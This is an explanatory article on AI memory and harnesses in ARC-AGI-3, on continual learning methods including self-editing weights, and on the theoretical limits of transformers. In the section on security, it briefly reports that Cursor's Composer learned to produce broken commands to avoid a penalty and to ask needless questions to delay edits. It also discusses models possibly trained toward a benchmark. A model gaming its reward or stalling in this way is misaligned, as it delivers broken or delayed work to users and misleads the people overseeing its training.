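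The new settings closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of Sol's difficulties therefore had causes other than poor memory. Memory became the main limit only once the model was good enough at everything else the games required.

When the adapter kept its history intact, GPT-6 Astra gained little from extra reasoning effort, scoring between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting turned off hidden reasoning altogether, the adapter had none to preserve, so the high score must have come from other parts of the history.

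Losing information also made the maximum-effort run more expensive. It cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the adapter. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

But the models also improved a lot without the adapter. In official tests, OpenAI's best score rose from 0.26% in March to 0.43% with GPT-5.5, 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with only its own notes. Some of this progress probably came from writing better notes. GPT-6 Astra described the game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves, which takes up much less room than a chain of thought.

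The memory setup changed somewhat over this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change to the official prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%, so the invitation alone can't account for much of the later rise.

All these models kept the same weights while they played. They needed a good record of what had happened to master an unfamiliar game, but no further training. But a game that takes a person a few minutes is a small test of memory, and it doesn't show that notes and summaries would be enough for a year-long job.

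### The dispute over fair harnesses

ARC Prize chose a plain harness so that every model would face the same conditions and weaknesses would be easy to see. OpenAI objects that discarding a model's reasoning isn't neutral, because its models keep that reasoning during training and when they run in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. A person who forgot every thought after each move of a puzzle would also do badly.

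A harness can help a model too much. The Decoder reported that a model using one hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not settings made for the test, as The Decoder reported after OpenAI's July result. He acknowledged that comparisons are less even when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

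That reporting matters because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many articles compared its 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the official harness. TNW was among those that made this comparison, and later corrected it. With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times its predecessor's score. OpenAI presented the 99.9% as a sign of artificial general intelligence, but ARC Prize declined to draw that conclusion.

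The adapter result is the more useful one for deciding whether to use GPT-6 Astra, since the necessary settings are available to any developer. The Standard result shows how well a model performs when it must select what to remember. The difference between the two results is most relevant to the claim that language models remember too little, because the weights stayed the same and only the treatment of the history changed.

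More elaborate software isn't always better. ARC Prize noted that one entry in a competition round for small models had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off. But specialised systems can do well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system that runs offline and scored 72.56%. That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the Standard harness, although the competition had its own rules and limits on computing power.

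### Did developers train for the test?

High scores could also reflect practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could prepare for the two older tests by generating new puzzles, solving them, checking the answers with a program and training on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, hardly anything in the real test might be new to the model. The foundation believes that this happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' own colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers. This shows that the model had seen material related to the tests, but not how much its score depended on that material.

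ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder because its official games are private and its designers reject a new game if one program that plays both it and an existing game could be less than half as long as two separate programs. Still, developers can study the 25 public games and build thousands of their own. TNW adds a reason for suspicion. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score had multiplied. Training on games could produce that pattern, but so could a real improvement in exploring unfamiliar situations, if the index hardly measures that skill.

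Targeted training could explain part of the rise in the Standard scores between March and November. It is a much weaker explanation for the gap between the two harnesses, because GPT-6 Astra had the same training with both. At most, practising games with its reasoning retained may have left it less prepared to play when its reasoning was not retained.

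## Learning after release

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities. An agent that has mastered an ARC-AGI-3 game has to start over if the harness deletes its history, because playing did not change its weights. S&P Global (2026) points out that what people call learning in a released model is usually just the effect of the text in its prompt. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses "continual learning" broadly enough to include saved memories and revised instructions. By that definition, agents that keep notes already learn continually, so the disagreement is about learning that changes the weights.

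### Why new training damages old abilities

Developers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Generating an answer takes only forward passes, while training also requires calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes more computation and memory. Many users also share one set of weights, so a change made for one user affects everyone.

The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is 1, so only w₁ matters. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 3, so both weights matter and the tasks share w₁.

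| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After the network is trained on A, its output on B is too low by 2. Both weights contribute equally to that error, so training on B raises each by 1. The network now gets B right but A wrong, even though it has the capacity to do both. Training doesn't correct the new error on A because the new data contains no example of A.

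IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the traditional remedies for forgetting into three groups, and each would work here. Replay mixes examples of A into the training on B. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks, which would keep w₁ near 1, so training on B would mainly change w₂. The third remedy adds new weights for each new skill.

A popular version of the third is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the addition can be the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,072 weights in total. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it can still damage abilities the model already had. The news outlet Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such additions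 to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but would never turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

Developers can limit forgetting because they have the old training data and can mix it with the new. DeepSeek's extra training on long texts, for example, didn't make V3.1 worse on shorter ones. A model that learned from one customer's work as it arrived would be more prone to forgetting, unless somebody kept supplying examples of everything else.

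### Training on the text at hand

Test-time training adjusts the weights while a model is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply it to long documents. Attention in their model covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, and anything older has to survive in the weights:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from the text before it.
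2. The software calculates the usual next-token penalty and adjusts the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the adjusted weights.

In symbols, with η for the size of the step:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the 1,000 tokens)

The gradient is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. Each adjusted layer also has a second set of feed-forward weights that never changes, to preserve knowledge from pretraining.

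In a toy version without attention, updating a conventionally trained network barely improved its predictions. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the updates on each practice text, measured the penalty along the way, and changed the starting weights so that the updates would work better next time. The toy network then predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted text slightly better than a comparable model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000. Most of the advantage in prediction came from tokens early in the text, so it doesn't show that the model made better use of a long context.

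The model also recalled details very poorly. When researchers planted a code in 128,000 tokens of text, the model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention. The model's 8,000-token window covers 6% of a text that long. At 64,000 tokens, the window covers 12.5% of the text, and the model found the code 13% of the time. It evidently found the code only when the code was still inside the window, and the weight updates didn't help. This makes sense because the updates reduce an average penalty, which a single random code hardly affects. A model that read a company's email this way might learn how the company works but would not remember the invoice numbers.

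The changes don't last either, because the model goes back to its starting weights for each new document. The adjusted weights are another memory of fixed size, like the states in linear attention, and their size matters in the same way. In a model with 24 layers, adjusting one or three layers wasn't enough to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer, but adjusting six was. Tandon and colleagues didn't test texts longer than 128,000 tokens or learning that carries over from one task to the next.

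*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adds that the choice of training text matters. In its method, the model first selects the passages that are relevant to the question and then trains only on those.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The memory network changes its own weights when its predictions about the text are badly wrong.

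*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea, comparing current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and can follow the present but form no new long-term memories. A transformer has the same gap because its attention takes in something new with every token, its feed-forward weights stay fixed, and no part of it updates at a rate in between.

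Their Hope architecture puts a chain of feed-forward blocks in that gap. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slow one changes less and keeps what it learns for longer. If the fast block overwrites something, the model can sometimes recover it from the slow one.

According to IBM's account of the results, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and found planted sentences better than Mamba 2. In the same account, IBM's Gabe Goodhart says the results don't solve the problem of forgetting. The slow blocks also have a limited number of weights, so new material eventually overwrites old material in them.

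### Models that write their own training data

Training directly on a new document teaches a model surprisingly little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which the model first writes better training material for itself. Given a passage, the model lists facts that follow from it. The software trains a copy of the model on this list with LoRA, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text.

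Reinforcement learning improves the lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the software trains and tests a separate copy of the model for each list. The model then learns to write lists more like the most successful ones. The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered correctly after different kinds of training.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
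|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and lists by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The tiny gain from the passage alone matches what Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies, where models could hardly use a fact they had seen in only one wording. But even with SEAL, the model failed to answer more than half of the questions correctly, though it can use the same passages well when they are in its context window. For a single document, pasting it into the prompt is easier and works better than training the model on it.

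SEAL also forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones, although in the researchers' tests its scores on them declined gradually and didn't collapse. Testing a single list takes 30–45 seconds because the software has to train and question a whole model. The method also needs ready-made questions for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that the model chooses only the training data and settings, while the procedure that changes the weights stays the same.

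Google's sleep framework, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), combines this method with Hope's blocks. At intervals, the model stops receiving new text and goes through two stages.

In the first, the model moves recent information out of a fast block before an update overwrites it. The software adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block, freezes the rest, and trains the new weights until the changed model gives nearly the same answers as the model did before the update. Older additions to the fast block are no longer needed, so the software clears them for reuse. The slowest block has no slower block to receive its contents, so its additions would presumably accumulate over years of use.

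In the second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about the new material, with some randomly chosen experts switched on to encourage unusual combinations. The software trains separate copies of the model on the most promising texts, and the model learns to write more like the ones that helped.

On the same test as SEAL, this method raised the share of correct answers from 31.9% to 48.9% for single passages. SEAL reached 46.7% in the same comparison. Without dreaming, the method reached only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from rehearsing generated text. With 200 passages, it led SEAL by 3 points.

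A better test of forgetting used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the models' pretraining data. When an ordinary model was given material on both in its context, one after the other, it lost most of the improvement it had shown with each language alone. Hope with three consolidation stages kept nearly all of it. But the test covered only two languages, and the models named in the study have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method still works after hundreds of sleeps, or in a model as large as the leading ones.

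### Editing weights without training

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), mainly at the University of Illinois, let a model edit its own weights without any training data. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5 27B its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session for making the edits. The software blocked all ordinary training. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems, and then submit its edit or withdraw it.

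In one session, 80.5% of the answers were cut off at the 4,096-token limit, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and slightly weakened that difference in an early layer. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The best edit came from a later series of eight sessions and raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. It increased one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer. The unedited model sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence, in one case 549 times. The edited model did this less often, possibly because a higher setting makes these layers' running memory fade faster.

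The gain is real, since the researchers fixed the test in advance and collected eight answers to each problem. But the edit corrected a bad habit, and the model learned no new mathematics from it. The gains also did not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights. Five of the eight sessions ended without an edit, and the other three gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Three unrelated results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance, so the order is weak evidence for Fan and colleagues' claim that the model only gets better.

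The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, which cut the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which raised accuracy to 33.0%. The damage was easy to spot because one weight was 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix, while the highest such ratio in the other matrices the model checked was about 162.

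Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed at both tasks. The version with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise. Fan and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited a different small model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit also stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly, and Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

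### What companies have released

As of early December 2026, no leading general-purpose model is known to learn from use by updating its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an undated essay on the forum LessWrong, says that none can. In November, Fan and colleagues still described language models as trained once and then frozen.

The nearest thing to a model that learns after release is Composer, a coding model from the programming-tools company Cursor. In March 2026 Cursor described how it retrains Composer on real users' sessions. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary, users of Composer 1.5 kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

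*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own test, close to GPT-5.5's 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's 64.8%. So a competitive model has, in one sense, learned from use, and the improvement lasts for all users. But its weights stay fixed between versions, so they don't adapt to a single user's project as the work goes on.

### Do models need to update their weights?

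In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer reports all four views.

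With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction has not come true in any released general-purpose model. Amodei may still be right, but the published evidence for his view is limited to modest gains on small models, and SEAL suffers from forgetting, which a solution would have to eliminate.

Others think that models can do without learning after release. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. His claim has held up well, since the models that settled famous mathematical problems and built a prototype operating system did so with frozen weights.

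In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel raises and then answers an objection to his own view. The objection is that although employees often need six months to become useful, nothing has to go back into the weights if those six months fit into the context window. By a rough calculation, eight hours of speech a day comes to about 100,000 tokens, or 12 million over 125 working days. That is twelve times the largest windows of the leading models, and in the conventional 70-billion-parameter design its key-value cache would take nearly 4 terabytes for one user. Notes and compaction make the record far smaller but lose detail.

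Patel argues that the weights must change, partly because a cache that grows with every lesson is impractical and partly because compressing experience helps a learner to generalise. Tandon and colleagues offer slight support for the second reason. Updating the weights improved predictions even in a model with full attention, which still had access to all the earlier text, but it lowered the penalty by only 0.018 from about 2.8.

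He also argues that today's reinforcement learning can't teach some skills. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times. This is a good argument that models must learn from few examples, but it doesn't show where they should store what they learn, since a model could write down the lesson from a lost case.

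His most convincing point is that little of what models encounter while serving users improves them, even though he estimates that this work takes 30–50% of an AI company's computing power. An agent's notes help only one customer, but using that experience to update the model's weights could help all of them. Cursor's results suggest that this works, although the gains so far are small.

Developers replace their models every few months, so the public knowledge in the weights need not be very old. But frozen weights lack private experience, such as why a particular factory stopped using a supplier. No published test compares an agent that keeps notes with one that updates its weights when both do the same job for months, so Patel's claim that such work requires weight updates is plausible but unproved.

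### Consistency, security and privacy

Even a reliable method would have drawbacks for customers. Goodhart says that fixed weights build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." If a new version arrived every five hours, a hospital that spent three weeks testing a model would have tested a version that no longer exists. The Rio Times makes the same point about models that edit themselves. A further concern, according to the LessWrong essay, is that AI safety research often assumes frozen weights. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it. Their edits are at least short programs that people can read and undo, unlike a change spread over billions of weights.

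Learning from users also gives users influence over the model. A group of them could deliberately reward racist answers, as Transformer points out. A model can also learn bad behavior that no user intended to teach it. Composer learned to produce broken commands because they let it avoid a penalty, and to ask needless questions because they delayed edits users might dislike.

Privacy may be the hardest of these problems. If a shared model learned from one law firm's documents about a secret merger, it might reveal the merger to a client on the other side. Deleting a file removes it from an agent's notes, but there is no similarly simple way to remove one document from the weights. A company could instead train a separate LoRA addition for each customer, which Transformer says takes about as much memory as a short phone video. This would keep each customer's secrets separate, but lessons from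 one customer's work wouldn't reach the others, and the model would no longer improve from the millions of jobs that Patel wants it to learn from.

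## What a model can compute in one pass, and what written reasoning adds

A model with 80 layers sends every token through the same 80 layers, whether the question is trivial or very hard. Learning after release would change the model's weights, but not how many steps it can take before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process at once, but it adds no layers. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model can't give every step its own layer.

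### A fixed number of layers

Computer scientists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains every problem that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, whatever the input's length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Such circuits can multiply long numbers, for example.

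*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer answering in a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes the numbers inside the network have roughly log n bits for a text of n tokens, just enough to record a position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real model uses.

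If standard conjectures are true, TC0 excludes several problems that ordinary programs solve easily, such as solving systems of linear equations or checking whether a path connects two points in a network. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has proved that these problems, or any others solvable in polynomial time, lie outside TC0.

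Wide belief in a conjecture is weaker evidence for it than it used to be, since AI models refuted several widely believed hypotheses in October 2026. There has also been progress in proving what circuits can't do. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof from November that any circuit checking a list for duplicates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. But the new bound limits the number of gates, not layers, and a circuit can check for duplicates in very few layers by comparing all pairs at once. The conjecture behind the cup example below remains open.

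The theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every reasoning model does.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, which is also what makes transformers practical to train. Each layer processes all the tokens of a text at once, so many processors can share the work. An older design, the recurrent network, reads one token at a time and updates a running state after each, so it takes as many sequential steps as there are tokens but is hard to train in parallel. Mamba, one of the designs with a fixed-size memory, also updates a running state, but Merrill and colleagues proved that it too stays within TC0, because its updates are simple enough to calculate in parallel.

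### Five cups and a long series of swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

A person can follow any number of swaps by remembering the current order, which is one of only 120. A single-layer recurrent network can learn to do the same. A transformer that has to answer in one pass probably can't do this once the series is long enough.

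The reason involves another class of problems, NC1, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if a fixed number of layers were enough for the cups, it would be enough for the whole class. Most specialists believe it isn't. A fixed number of layers is enough for three cups. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* shows that following chess moves can be as hard as tracking five cups if the notation gives only the starting and target squares, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the same for shuffled objects in a video.

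However, a network can track the cups with fewer layers than there are swaps. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it combines swaps 3 and 4 into another, and then combine the results in pairs. Eight swaps take 3 rounds, a thousand take 10, and a million take 20. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how many swaps a transformer can track this way. A transformer with 32 layers can handle 107 swaps, counting each swap as one token. Every four extra layers double that number, so one with 80 layers can handle about 440,000.

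So in a deep model, the theoretical limit may begin only at lengths that hardly anyone needs. But the calculation assumes an idealised transformer with the best possible weights, and a trained model may do much worse.

Li, Guo and Andreas examined what models learn when trained on such rearrangements in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). None of the models followed the series one step at a time. Some learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in a tree, much like the method above. Others began with a shortcut. Every swap changes the order from "even" to "odd" or back, so counting the swaps rules out half of the 120 possible orders. These models then had to find the right order among the remaining 60 by a less reliable method, and some did badly on long series. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although the researchers could influence it with an intermediate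 training task.

### Putting two facts together

A different line of research asks how many layers a model needs to combine facts. Suppose a prompt states who the mother of each of n people is, then states in which of n towns each mother was born. The question is where John's mother was born. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

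H × (d + 1) × p < n log₂ n

Here H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vector each head retrieves, and p is the number of bits per number.

The proof counts the information that can reach the word "John". Before the layer has run, nothing at that word identifies Helen as John's mother, so the layer can't search for Helen's birthplace. It would have to bring over enough information to answer for any mother. A complete list of birthplaces takes n log₂ n bits, because each of n mothers could have been born in any of n towns. But each head delivers only a weighted sum, which consists of d numbers, and one more number for the total weight. If the heads can't deliver enough information to distinguish every possible list, two different lists must produce the same result, and the layer will answer wrongly for at least one of them. The same counting argument shows that memories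 of fixed size are limited.

For a layer with 64 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the left side is 132,096 bits, so the theorem applies when there are about 10,000 people or more. With 20,000 people, the layer must get at least 18% of questions wrong on average over all possible lists.

A second layer removes this particular obstacle, because the first layer can retrieve "Helen" and the second can look up where Helen was born. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a similar way.

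The problem returns when the chain of facts is longer. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions over a long enough prompt unless its layers become very large, whereas one more layer makes the task easy. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, but it applies only to models in which tokens can't use later text, and to prompts that list the functions in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them. If tokens could use later text, the number of layers needed would grow only with the logarithm of L.

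The prompt must also be extraordinarily long. The theorem requires

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

For two layers with the same 64 heads, n would have to exceed 10^1,300 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Difficulties probably begin at a much smaller n, as they do for a single layer, but this proof can't show where. According to *Indexing* (2026), nobody has yet proved a comparable limit for transformers with several layers and unlimited numerical precision.

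In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Peng points out that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but problems can grow too. The article makes a stronger claim, describing the proofs as hard limits on what language models can do. That claim holds only for models that answer immediately. Chen, Peng and Wu also show that a single-layer transformer can compose all L functions if it writes down L intermediate results.

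### What written steps add

Each token in a chain of thought adds another pass through all the layers and records a partial result that later passes can read. To track the five cups, a model can write the new order after each swap. The next step needs only the latest order and the next swap. There are 120 orders and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 written tokens, well within current context windows.

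Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of written steps for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
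| Proportional to n | Tracking any finite set of states, including the cups, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs of what written steps make possible assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention is split equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores all others, and each layer can pick out part of a vector before rescaling it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result with fixed-precision numbers, showing that T written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates. In its experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on rearrangement tasks like the cups, especially in models with few layers.

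A very short chain of thought may add nothing, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a number of steps proportional to log n would help solve. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that once the number of steps is at least proportional to n, raising it to a slightly higher power, for example from n to n^1.01, makes new problems solvable. They first assume that the extra steps add nothing. By padding inputs with filler symbols, they show that n^1.02 steps would then add nothing either, nor would n^1.03, and so on up to n⁹. But a comparison with ordinary computers shows that n⁹ steps can solve problems that n steps cannot, so the assumption is false. No fixed ratio of written tokens to question tokens, such as ten to one, is therefore enough for every problem.

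A polynomial number of steps can be very large. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would be 100 million, a hundred times the largest context windows of the leading models. Some tasks need far fewer steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model can follow a chain of k links, similar to those in GraphWalks, by writing k tokens. *Indexing* cites a proof that a one-layer transformer can't do this with fewer tokens, at least if each attention head selects exactly one token.

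If the number of steps is unlimited, a transformer can carry out any calculation that a computer can, a property known as Turing completeness. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, use this to argue against the view that language models only imitate text. They compare the feed-forward step to a computer's processor and attention to its memory, except that attention finds information by similarity and not by address. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that such theory allows inputs of any length, while real context windows have a fixed maximum. This objection is minor, because every real computer also has finite memory, and a harness can add files as extra memory.

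A more serious objection is that Turing completeness is a property of the design. A transformer with random weights has the same design as Claude or GPT-6 but produces gibberish. The argument from Turing completeness refutes the claim that transformers can only match patterns, but it doesn't establish what any particular model has learned to do.

### Whether training finds the solution

All the positive results above prove that suitable weights exist. Haotian Ye, who worked on one of the early proofs about chain of thought, told Quanta Magazine that such a result doesn't mean real models will solve the problems, because that depends on how they are trained.

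*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using a simple task. The prompt lists the links of two chains in scrambled order, then gives a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain containing that point. If the usual conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this in one step for chains of every length. One layer is enough, however, when the model writes out intermediate steps.

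Training rewarded only the right final answer, which a model could find by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happened to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads to the efficient method of following the links forward one at a time, and that the model can then handle longer chains than those it was trained on.

This happens only if enough of the practice problems start near the end of a chain. Without such easy problems, the model hardly changes even after an exponentially long time. This is probably because one good step solves an easy problem, so the reward can be traced to that step. On a long chain, the model's answer early in training depends on many haphazard steps, and the reward carries little information about any of them.

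The proof covers only a transformer with one layer and linear attention, although the results of experiments on mathematics problems with Qwen models were consistent with it. The proof suggests that a model may fail at a task its architecture allows because the problems it was trained on were too hard.

Some well-known early failures probably had causes of this kind. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and her colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. It also solved none of the logic puzzles with five houses and five attributes per house. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. The trained model did well on similar problems but got only 2% right when the combination of lengths was new, such as a four-digit number times a three-digit one.

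Quanta Magazine presents these results alongside Peng's proofs, but the TC0 theorem doesn't explain them, because multiplication is in TC0 and the numbers were short. The models had failed to learn a method that works for numbers of any length. These models also predate the training that rewards written reasoning for reaching correct answers, so their scores reveal little about current models.

### Do small errors add up?

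Yann LeCun argues that writing more tokens creates a problem of its own. Suppose each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray for good. The chance that all n tokens stay on course is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, the chance for 1,000 tokens is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. For 10,000 tokens, it is less than one in 20,000. Peng and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which one wrong token sets off a cascade that ends in a hallucination.

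The calculation assumes that each token carries the same independent risk and that no later token can repair the damage. But a model can notice a mistake and correct it. If it does so for a share c of its errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With c = 0.9, the chance is 0.90 for 1,000 tokens and 0.37 for 10,000. A model that corrects nine errors in ten can therefore write a text ten times as long at the same risk.

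DeepSeek-R1's score on the AIME competition rose during training as its answers grew longer, which is evidence that longer reasoning can be more reliable. If the risk of error per token had stayed the same and no error could be corrected, the longer answers should have done worse.

But LeCun's argument still has some force, because at any fixed rate of correction below 100%, the chance of success falls towards zero as the text grows. A model that misinterprets a question may misinterpret it again when it checks its answer, in which case c is close to zero for that error. Outside checks help most here, because a compiler or a proof checker can reject a faulty step even if the model assigns it high confidence. Errors are more likely to accumulate in work without these checks, such as a long legal analysis.

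### Reasoning without writing

Written reasoning is slow because the model has to finish a whole pass and choose a token before it can take the next step. It also reduces each intermediate result to words. A looped transformer avoids this by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This adds sequential steps without adding weights, and the intermediate results remain vectors.

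*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a looped transformer can track five cups through a series of swaps of any length, and can determine whether two points in a network are connected, if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the length of the input. Under the usual conjectures, a chain of thought would need more than a logarithmic number of steps for either task, and making the layers wider would help even less. In experiments, the number of layers models needed to learn such tasks closely followed the theory.

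Small recursive models apply the same idea to puzzles. They start with a rough solution and pass it repeatedly through the same few layers, revising the whole grid each time. This suits Sudoku, where a digit that looks right in one corner can turn out to be impossible because of the digits in another. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to commit to the first digits before working out the rest, unless it has already solved the puzzle in its chain of thought.

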